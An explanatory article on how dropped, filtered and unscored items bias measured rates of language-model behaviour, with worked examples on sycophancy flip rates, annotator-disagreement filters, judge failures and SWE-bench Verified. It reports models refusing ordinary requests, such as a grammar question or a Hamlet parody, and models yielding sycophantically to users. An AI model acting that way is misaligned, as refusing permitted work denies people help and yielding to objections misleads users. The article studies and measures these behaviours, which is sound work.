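# How dropped and filtered items bias measured rates of AI model behaviour

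## How a behaviour rate is calculated and what dropped items do to it

A behavioural evaluation of a language model measures what the model tends to do rather than how much it knows. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers use these evaluations to find out how often a model refuses harmless requests, gives stereotyped answers, or abandons a correct answer because a user objected. The result is usually a percentage. Researchers give the model a few hundred or a few thousand test cases, label the replies, and divide the number of replies that show the behaviour by the number they managed to label.

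Researchers often label fewer cases than they started with. They discard some because human annotators disagree about them, and lose others because the model refuses to answer or the software crashes. Losing these cases hardly changes the measured percentage if they resemble the rest, but can change it a lot if they differ. Survey statisticians have studied the same problem for decades under the name nonresponse bias, since people who ignore a questionnaire may differ from people who fill it in.

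An *item* is one test case, made up of a question or scenario, the reply and its label. The *behaviour rate* is the share of items on which a model shows a given behaviour. The *full-set rate* is that share across all planned items, whether or not they were scored, and the *kept-set rate* is the share across the items that remain after losses and filters. *Coverage* is the number of scored items divided by the number of planned items. *Attrition* is the unplanned loss of items through refusals, crashes, unreadable answers or missing labels. *Filtering* is the deliberate removal of items by a rule, such as keeping only those on which annotators agreed.

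*Sycophancy* is yielding to a user's stated view or objection without good reason. Researchers mostly measure it with a *flip rate*, the share of items on which the model changes its answer after a user's suggestion or objection. But as Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a flip rate also includes cases where the model corrects its own mistake. Some answers would also have changed if the question had been asked again without an objection. Huang and Zhang therefore replay each conversation with the user's objection deleted, as a *matched control*, and subtract the control's flip rate from the flip rate with the objection.

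### The path of one item

A researcher might write the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with its reference answer, Canberra, and an objection for the user to make after the model replies. Once written, the item belongs to the planned set. Fixing that set early helps. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to label expressions of grievance in text, starts from a frozen, versioned population of sentences defined before any scoring.

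Human annotators then check the item. They may confirm that the question has a single right answer or, if there is none, decide whether a sample reply counts as yielding. They will agree on the Canberra question but may well disagree about a moral dilemma. If the team removes items that annotators disagree on, this filter is the first point at which items leave the set.

Next the model answers the question and then the objection. In Inspect Evals' *Sycophancy Eval*, a public test that runs on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, the objection is "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model may refuse or return nothing, or the connection may fail. Software settings determine whether the item still counts toward the rate. Under Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, an empty or badly formatted reply, or a refusal that the scorer detects, counts as a failed answer and stays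 in the denominator. If the scoring code crashes on an item, that item gets no score and drops out of the denominator.

A *judge*, meaning a language model that labels another model's replies, then reads the exchange and decides whether the model gave up the answer Canberra. The judge may also fail, either by declining to give a label or by writing something from which the software cannot extract a verdict. Inspect leaves such items out of its metrics. Its documentation gives the example of a run with four samples: a correct answer, a wrong answer, a scoring error and an unreadable verdict. The reported accuracy is 1/2, but the true accuracy over all four samples could be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4.

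The analysis is the last stage at which items can be dropped. Inspect Evals computes its rates only over items that the model first answered correctly, so an item that it wrongly answered with "Sydney" does not count. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) is stricter and computes its sycophancy rate only over questions that have passed three earlier screens. Small losses compound across stages, so four stages that each keep 95% of items leave 81% of the planned set.

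Some evaluations avoid dropping items by giving a fixed score to any item without a usable answer. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, scores refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect. Every model is therefore scored on the same 12,484 items, and none can raise its accuracy by abstaining on the hard ones. That seems right for an exam but less clearly right for a sycophancy test, because a model that refuses to continue after an objection has neither kept its answer nor given it up. An analyst who scores that item as "did not yield" keeps the denominator constant but records an outcome that was not observed.

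### How far the rate moves

Let P be the full-set rate, K the kept-set rate, D the rate among the dropped items, and c the coverage. The kept items make up a share c of the planned set and the dropped items make up the rest, so the full-set rate is a weighted average of the two:

P = c × K + (1 − c) × D

Subtracting P from K gives the error that a reader makes by taking the kept-set rate for the full-set rate:

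K − P = (1 − c) × (K − D)

In words, the error equals the share of items dropped, multiplied by the difference between the rate among kept items and the rate among dropped ones. The equation holds for any data set, whatever caused the losses, provided that the labels are right and each dropped item has a definite outcome, seen or unseen. Refusals may not have a definite outcome, so an analyst has to decide how to count them before D means anything.

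Low coverage alone does not bias a measured rate. Losing half the items puts the rate off by only 1 percentage point if the lost items have a rate 2 points higher than the kept ones, but losing 5% puts it off by 3 points if the difference is 60 points. Coverage therefore limits how large the error can be, but is a poor guide to its actual size. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a review of nonresponse in social surveys, cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured bias.

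The same identity has a second form. Let Y be 1 for an item on which the model shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 for a kept item and 0 for a dropped one. The average of Y × R over all planned items is cK, the average of Y is P, and the average of R is c. The covariance of Y and R, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is therefore cK − cP. Dividing by c gives

K − P = Cov(Y, R) / c

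Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived this form for surveys and administrative records. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, applied it to tests of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer. They gave GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic tasks, changed one intermediate value in each, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. It did on 50.7% of all tasks. Among the 51.5% of tasks that the model had originally answered correctly, the rate was 58.1%, which is 7.4 points higher. By the identity, the rate among the discarded tasks was about 43%.

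An analyst can split the covariance form by any recorded feature of the items. Pan and Pan split theirs by the number of operations in a task that an experimenter could edit. Variation between tasks with different numbers of these operations accounted for 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The other 4.2 points came from variation among tasks with the same number and remain unexplained. Four of the models they tested made errors, and all four had a positive gap, though the 95% interval included zero for two of them. The gaps also depend somewhat on how unreadable replies are scored. Pan and Pan counted them as failures, and every gap shrank when they treated them as missing.

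### A filter that reverses a ranking

Suppose a sycophancy evaluation has 1,000 items. When model A is asked each question repeatedly, with no user objection, it answers consistently on 800 items (the firm items) and splits its answers between the options on the other 200 (the *near-boundary*, or borderline, items). When a user objects, model A changes its answer on 10% of the firm items and 50% of the borderline ones. That is 80 + 100 = 180 items, so the full-set rate is 18%.

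The difference between the two groups in the example is realistic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats a user's suggestion as a push against the lead of the model's own answer, which flips only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on items near the boundary, where the lead is small, than on items where the model never wavered.

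Suppose an analyst now removes the borderline items, perhaps on the reasonable ground that changing one's mind about a toss-up is hardly sycophancy. Coverage falls to 0.8 and the rate falls from 18% to 10%. The identity gives the same change: 0.2 × (10 − 50) = −8 points. If the analyst had removed the same number of items (200) at random, the expected rate would have stayed at 18%, with a typical scatter of about 0.6 points.

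On the same test, Model B is firm on 940 items and yields on 15% of them. It is undecided on 60 items and yields on half of those.

| | Firm items | Borderline items | Full-set rate | Rate after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% of 800 | 50% of 200 | 18.0% | 10% |
| Model B | 15% of 940 | 50% of 60 | 17.1% | 15% |

On the full set, model A's sycophancy rate is 0.9 points higher than model B's. The filter lowers A's rate by 8 points and B's by only 2.1, so after filtering, B's rate is 5 points higher than A's.

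The filtered ranking reflects a real difference between the models. Model B yields more often than A when it is sure of its answer and just as often when it is unsure. Model A has the higher full-set rate only because it is unsure more often. If B had 200 borderline items and kept its two rates, its full-set rate would be 22%. The right ranking to use depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Why a larger test does not help

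More data narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias from dropped items. With 800 kept items and a rate of 10%, model A's 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 12%. A test ten times as large, with 8,000 kept items, narrows it to between 9.3% and 10.7%. The full-set rate is still 18%, which is about 7.5 standard errors from the estimate in the small test and about 24 in the large one.

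The confidence interval reflects only random variation in sampling the kind of items that survive. This variation averages out as items are added, so the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. The two factors in the identity, the share of items lost and the difference between kept and lost items, don't depend on the number of items. A bigger test with the same filter therefore narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

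Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", and shows that a small defect can cause it. From a survey of the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million voters, 1% of the electorate, are as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. For model A, the correlation between yielding and surviving the filter is much stronger, about −0.42. The yielding rate in a random sample of 100 of its planned items, all labelled, would typically be within 4 percentage points of 18%, closer than the rate from any number of firm items could be.

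Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove systematic errors from other sources either. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fitted a model of judge bias to a public set of comparisons between chatbots and found that the judges' biases included a preference for whichever reply came second. More comparisons collected under the same protocol would not have removed that preference.

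### Three kinds of missingness

Whether dropped items bias a measured rate depends on why they were dropped. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes missing data. Statisticians still sort these processes into three classes based on his work. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* is a plain introduction to them.

Data are *missing completely at random* when every item has the same chance of being lost. For example, a model provider's servers might fail occasionally for reasons unrelated to the conversation, losing 5% of the items. This makes the measured rate less precise but doesn't change its expected value. Losses are probably random in this sense less often than they appear to be. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, one judge was missing only 0.6% of its scores, a loss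 small enough to look random. But when the researchers reran the missing items for the judges they hosted themselves, the same outputs were missing again. The missing scores were also concentrated in particular judges and metrics and, for one judge, in longer prompts.

In the second class, data are *missing at random*. The name is confusing, because the loss can depend on recorded information about the item, such as prompt length. Once that information is known, the loss must not depend on the unseen outcome. Suppose that a model yields in 10% of 700 short conversations and 30% of 300 long ones, for a full-set rate of 16%. The judge loses half of the long conversations, regardless of whether the model yielded. The kept-set rate is then 115 out of 850, or 13.5%, which is too low. Since the analyst knows the length of every conversation, including the lost ones, reweighting the long conversations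 to their planned 30% share restores the 16% rate.

The kept-set rate can therefore be biased even when items are "missing at random". The filter on model A's borderline items depends only on a recorded feature, yet it moved the rate by 8 points. If the outcomes on those items were lost, reweighting could not correct the rate, because there would be no borderline items left to reweight.

In the third class, data *missing not at random*, the loss depends on the unseen outcome even after the analyst accounts for everything on record. For example, a judge might decline to label a reply because the model has given in to a user's false claim about a drug dose and the reply contains dangerous advice. If the model gives in on 160 of 1,000 items and the judge declines to label half of those 160, the kept-set rate is 80 out of 920, or 8.7%. Coverage is 92%, but the reported rate is little more than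 half the true rate of 16%.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how strongly judges react to the wording of their instructions, found that one judge declined to rate the relevance of a quarter of the items, while another, given identical prompts, declined none. *JudgeSense* describes the missing verdicts as not missing at random. That is plausible for sensitive material, but the kept labels alone cannot prove it or rule it out, because verdicts missing at random and verdicts not missing at random differ only in the labels that nobody has. Analysts who suspect that verdicts are not missing at random can use worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest rates that the missing labels allow.

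### When the tested change decides which items survive

Many evaluations compare two conditions, such as a conversation with and without an objection, two wordings of a judge's instructions, or a model before and after training. Both conditions start with the same items, but if the condition affects which items are dropped, the two rates are calculated from different sets of items. The difference between the rates then combines any change in behaviour with the effect of the change in items.

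Dropped items alone can change a measured rate. Suppose a model yields on 200 of 1,000 items, and a researcher tries two wordings of the judge's instructions on the same replies. Every label the judge gives is correct under both wordings. With the first, the judge labels every reply, and the rate is 20%. With the second, it declines to label 100 of the 200 replies in which the model yielded, and the rate is 100 out of 900, or 11%. *JudgeSense* gives this effect as its reason for treating judge refusals as an outcome of the rewording, and for publishing worst-case bounds next to the estimate from answered items.

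In political science, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort the results of sound experiments by controlling for, or selecting on, something the experiment could have changed. Coppock (2019) discusses an example in which researchers emailed US election officials under names that suggested either a non-Latino White or a Latino sender. The officials answered 70.5% of the emails from White names and 64.8% of those from Latino names, and the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. But some officials may answer only White senders. If those officials also write curtly, their replies lower the average friendliness towards White names but not towards Latino names. Latino senders could then appear to get warmer treatment because the least friendly officials ignored them.

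Training a model can have the same effect, which Han (2026) traced item by item in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han tested a model before and after a stage of safety training, using KoBBQ, a set of Korean questions about social groups. On its ambiguous items, the text gives no basis for an answer, so the right response is "unknown". Stereotyped answers fell from 17.2% to 6.7% of scored items. But their share of the items the model did answer, a common statistic for such tests, rose from 86.2% to 93.0%.

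Both figures are correct. Before the training, the model gave a substantive answer to 1,620 items, and 1,397 of those answers were stereotyped. Afterwards it gave a substantive answer to 575, of which 535 were stereotyped. It now answered "unknown" on 827 of the 1,397 items, and gave only 11 new stereotyped answers on items where it had previously abstained. The training removed most of the stereotyped answers but an even larger proportion of the few opposite answers, so the stereotyped share of the remaining answers rose. Reading that rise as a growing preference for stereotypes would get the effect of the training backwards. Han also does not treat the share as evidence of what the model would prefer on a fixed set of items.

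The manipulated feature can also be a single word in the prompt. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models about social situations that involved either an American or a North Korean. One of them, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. If refusals are dropped, as is customary, a comparison of how the model writes about the two nationalities uses only 17 North Korean replies and 40 American ones. It also leaves out the unequal refusals, which are arguably the plainest difference in treatment. Kashif and colleagues recommend that auditors report refusal as a separate outcome, alongside the rate among completed answers.

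Another partial remedy is to compare only items that have a valid result in both conditions. Huang and Zhang average their effects over items with valid replies both under pressure and in the control. Both conditions then cover the same items, though fewer than they planned.

### Bias or a different question

A kept-set rate is a valid measure of behaviour on the kept items. Here, it shows that model A yields exactly 10% of the time when it is sure of its answer, which is a sensible thing to measure. It is wrong to read 10% as how often model A yields on the whole test. The quantity that an estimate is meant to measure is called its estimand. These two rates are different estimands, and bias is defined with respect to a particular estimand.

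It is sometimes better to measure a rate on only some of the items. A study of capitulation, for example, has good reason to begin with items that the model first got right, because a model cannot abandon a correct answer it never gave. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) goes further and replaces the single flip rate with four rates, for sycophancy, regression, correction and self-correction, each with its own denominator. Such rates cause few problems as long as they are reported with their denominators. In practice, writers tend to leave the denominator out of abstracts and tables of models, where "yields on 10% of the items it holds firmly" becomes "yields 10% of the time".

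Attrition is harder to defend in this way than filtering. A filter's rule describes the items that remain, but the items left after crashes, refusals and unreadable verdicts often can't be described except as the ones that weren't lost. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* presents its results as describing the responses that every judge was able to score, which is accurate, but hardly anyone would set out to study that population.

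Models can be hard to compare even with a clean filtering rule. When an analyst filters by each model's own confidence, model A's 10% is a rate over 800 items and model B's 15% is a rate over 940, and the two sets may differ. Each rate is clear for its own model, but comparing them measures the effect of sureness in general only if the items A is sure of and the items B is sure of are about equally hard to defend under pressure. The filter doesn't ensure that. Pooling such sets makes the result even harder to interpret. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* keeps a random sample of sentences separate from samples chosen by the words in them, because a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture of the chosen samples "estimates no well-defined quantity". It bases its claims about the whole population only on the random sample, or on a sample reweighted to match a stated population.

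## Dropping items on which annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree about a test question, for example over which of two replies is better, and later about whether a model's reply shows the behaviour. Researchers often drop disputed items at either stage.

### The usual rules and the case for them

The mildest rule is a *majority vote*, which gives each item the label that most annotators chose and drops only ties. *Unanimity* keeps an item only if every annotator chose the same label. A *minimum vote margin* falls between the two in strictness. For ratings on a scale, the equivalent rule limits how far apart the ratings may be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had two people rate each Korean chatbot reply in a set from 1 to 5. They averaged ratings that were at most one point apart and dropped the reply otherwise. Under *expert adjudication*, a reviewer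 settles the label of each disputed item or discards it.

The case for such rules is that a score against a wrong label is meaningless. An early build of *JudgeSense* used the same chatbot replies in several comparisons, and some of the resulting labels contradicted each other. In that build, a judge that reasoned correctly and consistently was marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.

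Labelling errors can also distort a rate when annotators are equally likely to mislabel either kind of reply. Suppose a model yields to the user on 10% of items and holds firm on the rest, and each annotator independently mislabels 10% of each kind. A single annotator will then report a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, because there are nine times as many firm replies to mislabel. Taking the majority label of three annotators gives 12.2%. Keeping only the replies on which all three agree gives 10.1%, almost exactly the true rate, but drops 27% of the items.

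Keeping only the items on which annotators are unanimous works here because every reply has a true label and the annotators are equally likely to mislabel any reply. Whether an item is kept therefore doesn't depend on whether the model yielded.

### What unanimity does to ambiguous replies

Suppose instead that the annotators make no mistakes but the replies are borderline. For example, the model defends its answer, then adds that the user has a fair point and could be right. Careful readers will disagree about whether that counts as yielding.

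Let each of three annotators independently call a reply sycophantic with probability p. All three say yes with probability p³ and all three say no with probability (1 − p)³, so unanimity keeps the reply with probability

p³ + (1 − p)³

At p = 0.3, the share of replies kept is 0.027 + 0.343 = 0.37, and only 0.027 / 0.37 = 7.3% of those are labelled "sycophantic". This is far below the 21.6% given by the majority label and the 30% given by averaging all the individual votes. A researcher could reasonably report either of those two figures as the full-set rate, using 21.6% to count replies or 30% to count judgements.

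A reply splits the panel two to one with a "yes" majority with probability 3p²(1 − p), and with a "no" majority with probability 3p(1 − p)². The share of split replies with a "yes" majority is therefore exactly p, or 30%. Requiring unanimity drops these split replies, which make up 63% of the total. By the identity K − P = (1 − c) × (K − D), this changes the measured rate by 0.63 × (7.3 − 30) = −14.3 percentage points, from 21.6% to 7.3%.

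At p = 0.7 the effect is reversed, and requiring unanimity raises the rate from 78.4% to 92.7%. If all replies are about equally ambiguous, requiring unanimity raises the rate when their p is above one half and lowers it when their p is below.

Most real datasets also contain clear cases, which can change the direction of the bias. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, the model clearly keeps its position in 600 and clearly gives it up in 100, while the other 300 are borderline.

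| Replies | Average vote | Majority label | Unanimous only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borderline, p = 0.3 | 30.0% | 21.6% | 7.3% | 37% |
| All borderline, p = 0.7 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 92.7% | 37% |
| 700 clear, 300 borderline at p = 0.3 | 19.0% | 16.5% | 13.3% | 81% |
| 700 clear, 300 borderline at p = 0.7 | 31.0% | 33.5% | 25.0% | 81% |

In the last row, annotators lean towards "yes" on the borderline replies. Requiring unanimity lowers the rate from 33.5% to 25% because the dropped replies have a rate of 70%. If a behaviour is rare among the clear cases, as sycophancy often is, requiring unanimity will usually make it look even rarer.

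Adding annotators makes this worse. With five annotators and p = 0.3 for every reply, requiring unanimity keeps only 17% of the replies, and 1.4% of those carry the label. Real annotators agree more often than this calculation implies, because they read the same guidelines and share many assumptions.

### How many items the rules remove

The share of items lost varies widely between data sets. *JudgeSense* took its preference items from MT-Bench, a public collection of human votes on which of two chatbot replies is better. It required at least two votes and a clear majority, and 607 of the 907 comparisons failed that rule. It also dropped one duplicate, 67 comparisons whose labels contradicted another item's, and 102 to balance the lengths of winning and losing replies, which left 130 (14%). Not all of the 607 were disputed, because a comparison with a single vote also fails the rule.

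The order in which the developers resolved the contradictions also affected which items remained, because when two items conflict, keeping one means dropping the other. Keeping the items with the strongest majorities first would have left 106 items, 90.6% of them unanimous. Keeping the most contested items first left 130, 75.4% of them unanimous. Both versions have nearly the same number of unanimous items (96 and 98), but the second has 32 contested items instead of 10. *JudgeSense* uses the second version because its developers reasoned that a set on which people nearly always agreed cannot separate a competent judge from a mediocre one.

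A judge that is right on 95% of unanimous items and 65% of contested items would score 92% on the smaller set and 88% on the larger one, a difference due entirely to the sorting order.

Longer replies won more often, so to balance the items by length, the developers had to remove items only from the group where the longer reply won. An earlier build chose which items to remove by vote margin, which left 16% of the items in one group unanimous, against 54% in the other. A judge that was unusually good at close calls would then have appeared biased about length. The released version matches the two groups on vote patterns, with 49 unanimous comparisons in each.

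Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *URDUMMLU*, dropped a much smaller share of their items. They collected multiple-choice questions from Pakistani school exams that came without answer keys, and had two annotators answer each one. They kept a question if both annotators chose the same option and neither flagged a problem or marked it "unsure". They kept 14,459 of 17,565 questions (82%). Of the 3,106 they dropped, 1,611 (51.9%) were excluded because the annotators disagreed about the answer, 1,247 because they were flagged, 243 because an annotator was unsure, and five because they had only one annotation.

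This procedure favours questions that are quick to check. The guidelines set a pace of 15 to 30 seconds per question, including any web search. Annotators were to choose "unsure" if they could not settle the answer within about a minute, or if it needed specialist knowledge such as fine points of Islamic law. Many of these questions are probably hard for models too. The two annotators disagreed on 10% of the questions that both answered without flagging a problem. If a model's accuracy on those questions were 20 points lower than on the rest, dropping them would raise its score by 2 points.

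The filter also applied to only about half of the benchmark. The other questions came from websites that published their own answers, and Tabassum and colleagues removed 60 of 14,416 at the corresponding stage. A difference in accuracy between exam questions and website questions could therefore partly reflect how strictly each group was filtered.

Adjudication can keep nearly all the items on which annotators disagree. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents notice risks while using software tools, and whether they then act safely. Three people labelled each of 251 samples of agents' reasoning and actions to check the study's judge models. Reviewers settled the unresolved cases and dropped only eight samples, four from scenarios with no clear user request and four that had more than one defensible label. The three annotators had all agreed on 165 of the remaining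 243 samples, so a unanimity rule would have removed about a third of them. Shang and colleagues also stored the reviewers' final labels separately from the original votes, so others can see which labels were contested.

### Error or real disagreement

Dropping disputed items can correct a measured rate or bias it, depending largely on why the annotators disagreed. For a long time, researchers in language processing mostly treated disagreement as noise around a single right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, challenged this view for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreements persisted when they collected more ratings and gave raters more context. If the disagreements had been random mistakes, more ratings should have produced a consensus.

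Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, showed how ignoring disagreement among annotators affects reported performance. They estimated the label each annotator would give consistently, to remove random slips, and compared classifiers with those individual labels instead of the majority's. The rate at which a toxicity classifier ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one fell from 0.95 to 0.73. On this view, a split vote is a fact about the item, and a data set without split votes misrepresents how people see the material.

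Some disagreement is just error. Son and colleagues examined the replies whose two ratings were more than two points apart, about 8% of the total. Often an annotator had given the same score to many replies in very little time, or had spent more than 1,000 seconds on one, which suggests carelessness or lost concentration. In the Urdu exam questions, the flagged items mainly had scanning errors or malformed answer options. One physics question had lost its superscripts, which made every option wrong, and keeping questions like that adds no information about human opinion.

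A filter can also remove bad labels without obviously removing hard cases. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, generated pairs of customer-service conversations by instructing an agent to perform better in one than in the other, and labelled each pair according to those instructions. They kept a pair only if two small language models both preferred the conversation that was meant to be better.

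To test this filter, three people judged each of 150 unfiltered pairs. The intended label matched the human majority on 73.3% of all pairs and on 84.6% of the 104 that passed. The annotators' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.49 for all pairs and 1.51 for those that passed, which suggests that the filter didn't keep mainly the easy pairs. The first model rejected 36 pairs, and the intended label agreed with the human majority on only 14 of them, so the model seems to have removed mostly mislabelled pairs.

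This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the study had too few rejected pairs to reliably detect a difference in confidence smaller than about 0.2 points. The second model rejected only ten pairs, eight of which had the right label according to the human majority.

Confidence is also just one sign of difficulty. Chang and colleagues replaced rejected pairs with newly generated ones, up to twice. They filled 96% of the planned places for pairs contrasting good with bad service, but 84% for pairs contrasting bad with acceptable service. Pairs with a smaller difference in quality were still more likely to be missing, although replacing rejected pairs kept the final mix closer to the plan than dropping them would have.

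The filter in *PADMÉ* compares model verdicts with an intended label, so it doesn't show what happens when researchers require human annotators to agree. Some model-based filters instead select items on which agreement is low.

### Removing faulty tasks from SWE-bench

A well-known recent case of human filtering involves the coding benchmark SWE-bench. A model must fix real problems in public software projects, and each project's own tests check whether the fix works. Some tasks could not be solved fairly because the description left out something essential or valid solutions failed the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers per task, and published 500 of them as *SWE-bench Verified*.

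The rule was stricter than a majority vote. Each developer rated the problems in a task from 0 to 3, and a single rating of 2 or more removed the task. This excluded 68.3% of the tasks. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the filtered one. If those two runs are comparable, GPT-4o scored about 8% on the excluded tasks.

The score could have doubled because OpenAI removed broken tasks or because it removed hard ones. To tell which, OpenAI compared scores within groups of tasks that the developers thought would take about equally long. Scores rose within these groups too, which suggests that OpenAI removed broken tasks at every level of difficulty. This is good evidence against a simple shift towards easier tasks. But because any one of three reviewers could veto a task, the process will also have removed some tasks that were merely open to interpretation.

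Many faulty tasks also remained in the set. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI had also audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the full 500. The share among all 500 is probably well below 59.4%, because OpenAI audited tasks the model had trouble solving, and models are more likely to fail broken tasks. As models improve, broken tasks make up a growing share of their remaining failures, so a flaw that hardly mattered in 2024 can dominate comparisons between the best models two years later.

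### Sycophancy tests that rely on a crowd's verdict

Tests of *social sycophancy*, meaning excessive validation of a user's actions or self-image, have no answer key. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a crowd's opinion instead. One of its tests takes posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. It selects posts where the community judged the writer to be in the wrong, and measures how often a model responds that the writer was not.

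A clear verdict is almost a requirement here, because when readers are evenly divided about a quarrel, a model that sides with the writer may hold one of two reasonable views. But a rate measured only on clear verdicts is weak evidence of how models handle contested quarrels, which could well be a large part of what people bring to a chatbot. Models probably side with the writer more often in those cases. If so, a looser threshold that admitted narrow "in the wrong" verdicts would raise the measured rate without any change in the models.

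Another test in *ELEPHANT* depends less on the crowd. It presents the same conflict from each side in turn and checks whether the model supports whoever is asking. The models supported both sides in 48% of cases. Researchers could run a test like this on contested conflicts too, since it measures sycophancy by whether the model's view changes with the speaker. They would still have to allow for conflicts in which neither side did anything wrong.

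### Why judges look better on items that people agree about

Dropping items on which annotators disagree also affects how researchers check their judge models. They usually compare a judge's labels with human labels on a small sample, then use the judge to label everything else. If they first remove the disputed items, they test the judge only on the easiest ones, which tend to have obvious features that a judge can detect too. On disputed items those features are weaker and the majority label is less certain, so the judge will match it less often.

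In *AURA-Eval*, a panel of five judge models labelled 84 agent actions as safe or unsafe, and matched the human label on 66 of them (78.6%). The panel matched the human label on 37 of the 38 actions where all five judges agreed (97.4%), but on only 29 of the 46 where a majority agreed (63.0%). The actions are grouped by agreement among the judges, not among humans, so these figures don't directly measure the effect of dropping items on which human annotators disagreed. They do show that accuracy on clear cases can be a very poor guide to accuracy on the rest.

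Suppose a researcher validates a judge on clear cases only, finds 97.4% accuracy, and uses it to label 1,000 replies. The researcher would expect about 26 wrong labels, which could move the behaviour rate by at most 2.6 points. But if 300 of the replies are contested and the judge is right on only 63% of those, they alone produce 111 wrong labels. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but if all 111 were cases where the judge missed the behaviour, the measured rate could be 11 points too low.

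Dropping ties can hide errors in the same way. Shang and colleagues also had their judges rate, on a four-level scale, how clearly an agent's reasoning had recognised a risk. The panel matched the human label on 68.2% of samples, but that figure excludes the 16 samples, out of 82, on which the judges tied. Counting the ties as failures lowers it to 55%.

Son and colleagues' Korean ratings show a similar contrast between two tasks. In one, a judge scored single replies from 1 to 5. In the other, it chose between a reply that people had rated above 3 and one they had rated 2 or lower, so every pair differed clearly in quality. GPT-4o was right on 61.3% of single ratings and 87.8% of pairs, while guessing would give 30.9% and 50%. If guessing is set to 0 and a perfect score to 1, GPT-4o's results become 0.44 and 0.76, so the higher chance level explains only part of the gap. The tasks also differ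 in other ways, and choosing between two replies may be easier than scoring one.

The clear pairs also made weak judges look nearly as good as strong ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was right on 82.1% of pairs, less than 6 percentage points behind GPT-4o. On single ratings, Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.0%, no better than guessing.

Researchers can solve much of this problem by planning how they sample. Shang and colleagues deliberately included cases where the judges agreed, partly agreed and split in their validation sample. The mix may differ in the whole benchmark, so the overall 78.6% doesn't estimate accuracy there, but researchers can reweight the separate figures. For example, if all five judges agreed on 80% of the benchmark's actions, their expected accuracy would be 0.8 × 97.4 + 0.2 × 63.0, or about 90.5%. This reweighting isn't possible if the validation sample contains only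 clear cases.

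## Model replies and agent runs that never receive a score

Even after a research team has settled on its items, some model responses yield no usable answer. The model may decline to answer, its provider may block the reply, or the scoring software may fail to find an answer in it. *Agents*, models that use tools over many steps, can also crash or run out of time. These outcomes appear differently in the logs.

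| Exit | Usual trace | What a quick check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | The reply declines the request | Refusals that don't use the expected phrases |
| Blank reply | The request succeeds but returns no text | The cause, which the logs may not give |
| Provider's safety filter | The log records blocked content | To someone reading only the text, it looks like a blank reply |
| Unreadable answer | The software finds no answer in the required format | The answer may be there, and may be right |
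| Length cut-off | The reply reaches its limit in tokens (word fragments) | The reply may already contain an answer |
| Crash | A program stops with an error | The agent's own actions may have caused it |
| Timeout | The run reaches its limit on time or steps | The agent may already have finished the work |
| Infrastructure error | A connection, login or setup step fails | Long runs have more chances to hit one |

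The text of a reply is often not enough to tell these apart. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 236 expert-written questions about language and literature, then asked reworded versions of most of them. In the second run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave no answer to 47 of 2,131 prompts, and according to the logs, safety guardrails blocked all 47. It had also returned six blanks in the first run, but the researchers could not confirm the cause. One of those six questions asked for a linguistic analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous".

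Refusals that contain text are easier to overlook than blank replies. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer a grammar question about the phrase "in sexless marriages". GPT-5.6 Sol treated a parody of Hamlet's soliloquy as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. Neither reply was blank, so both went to the scorers as ordinary answers.

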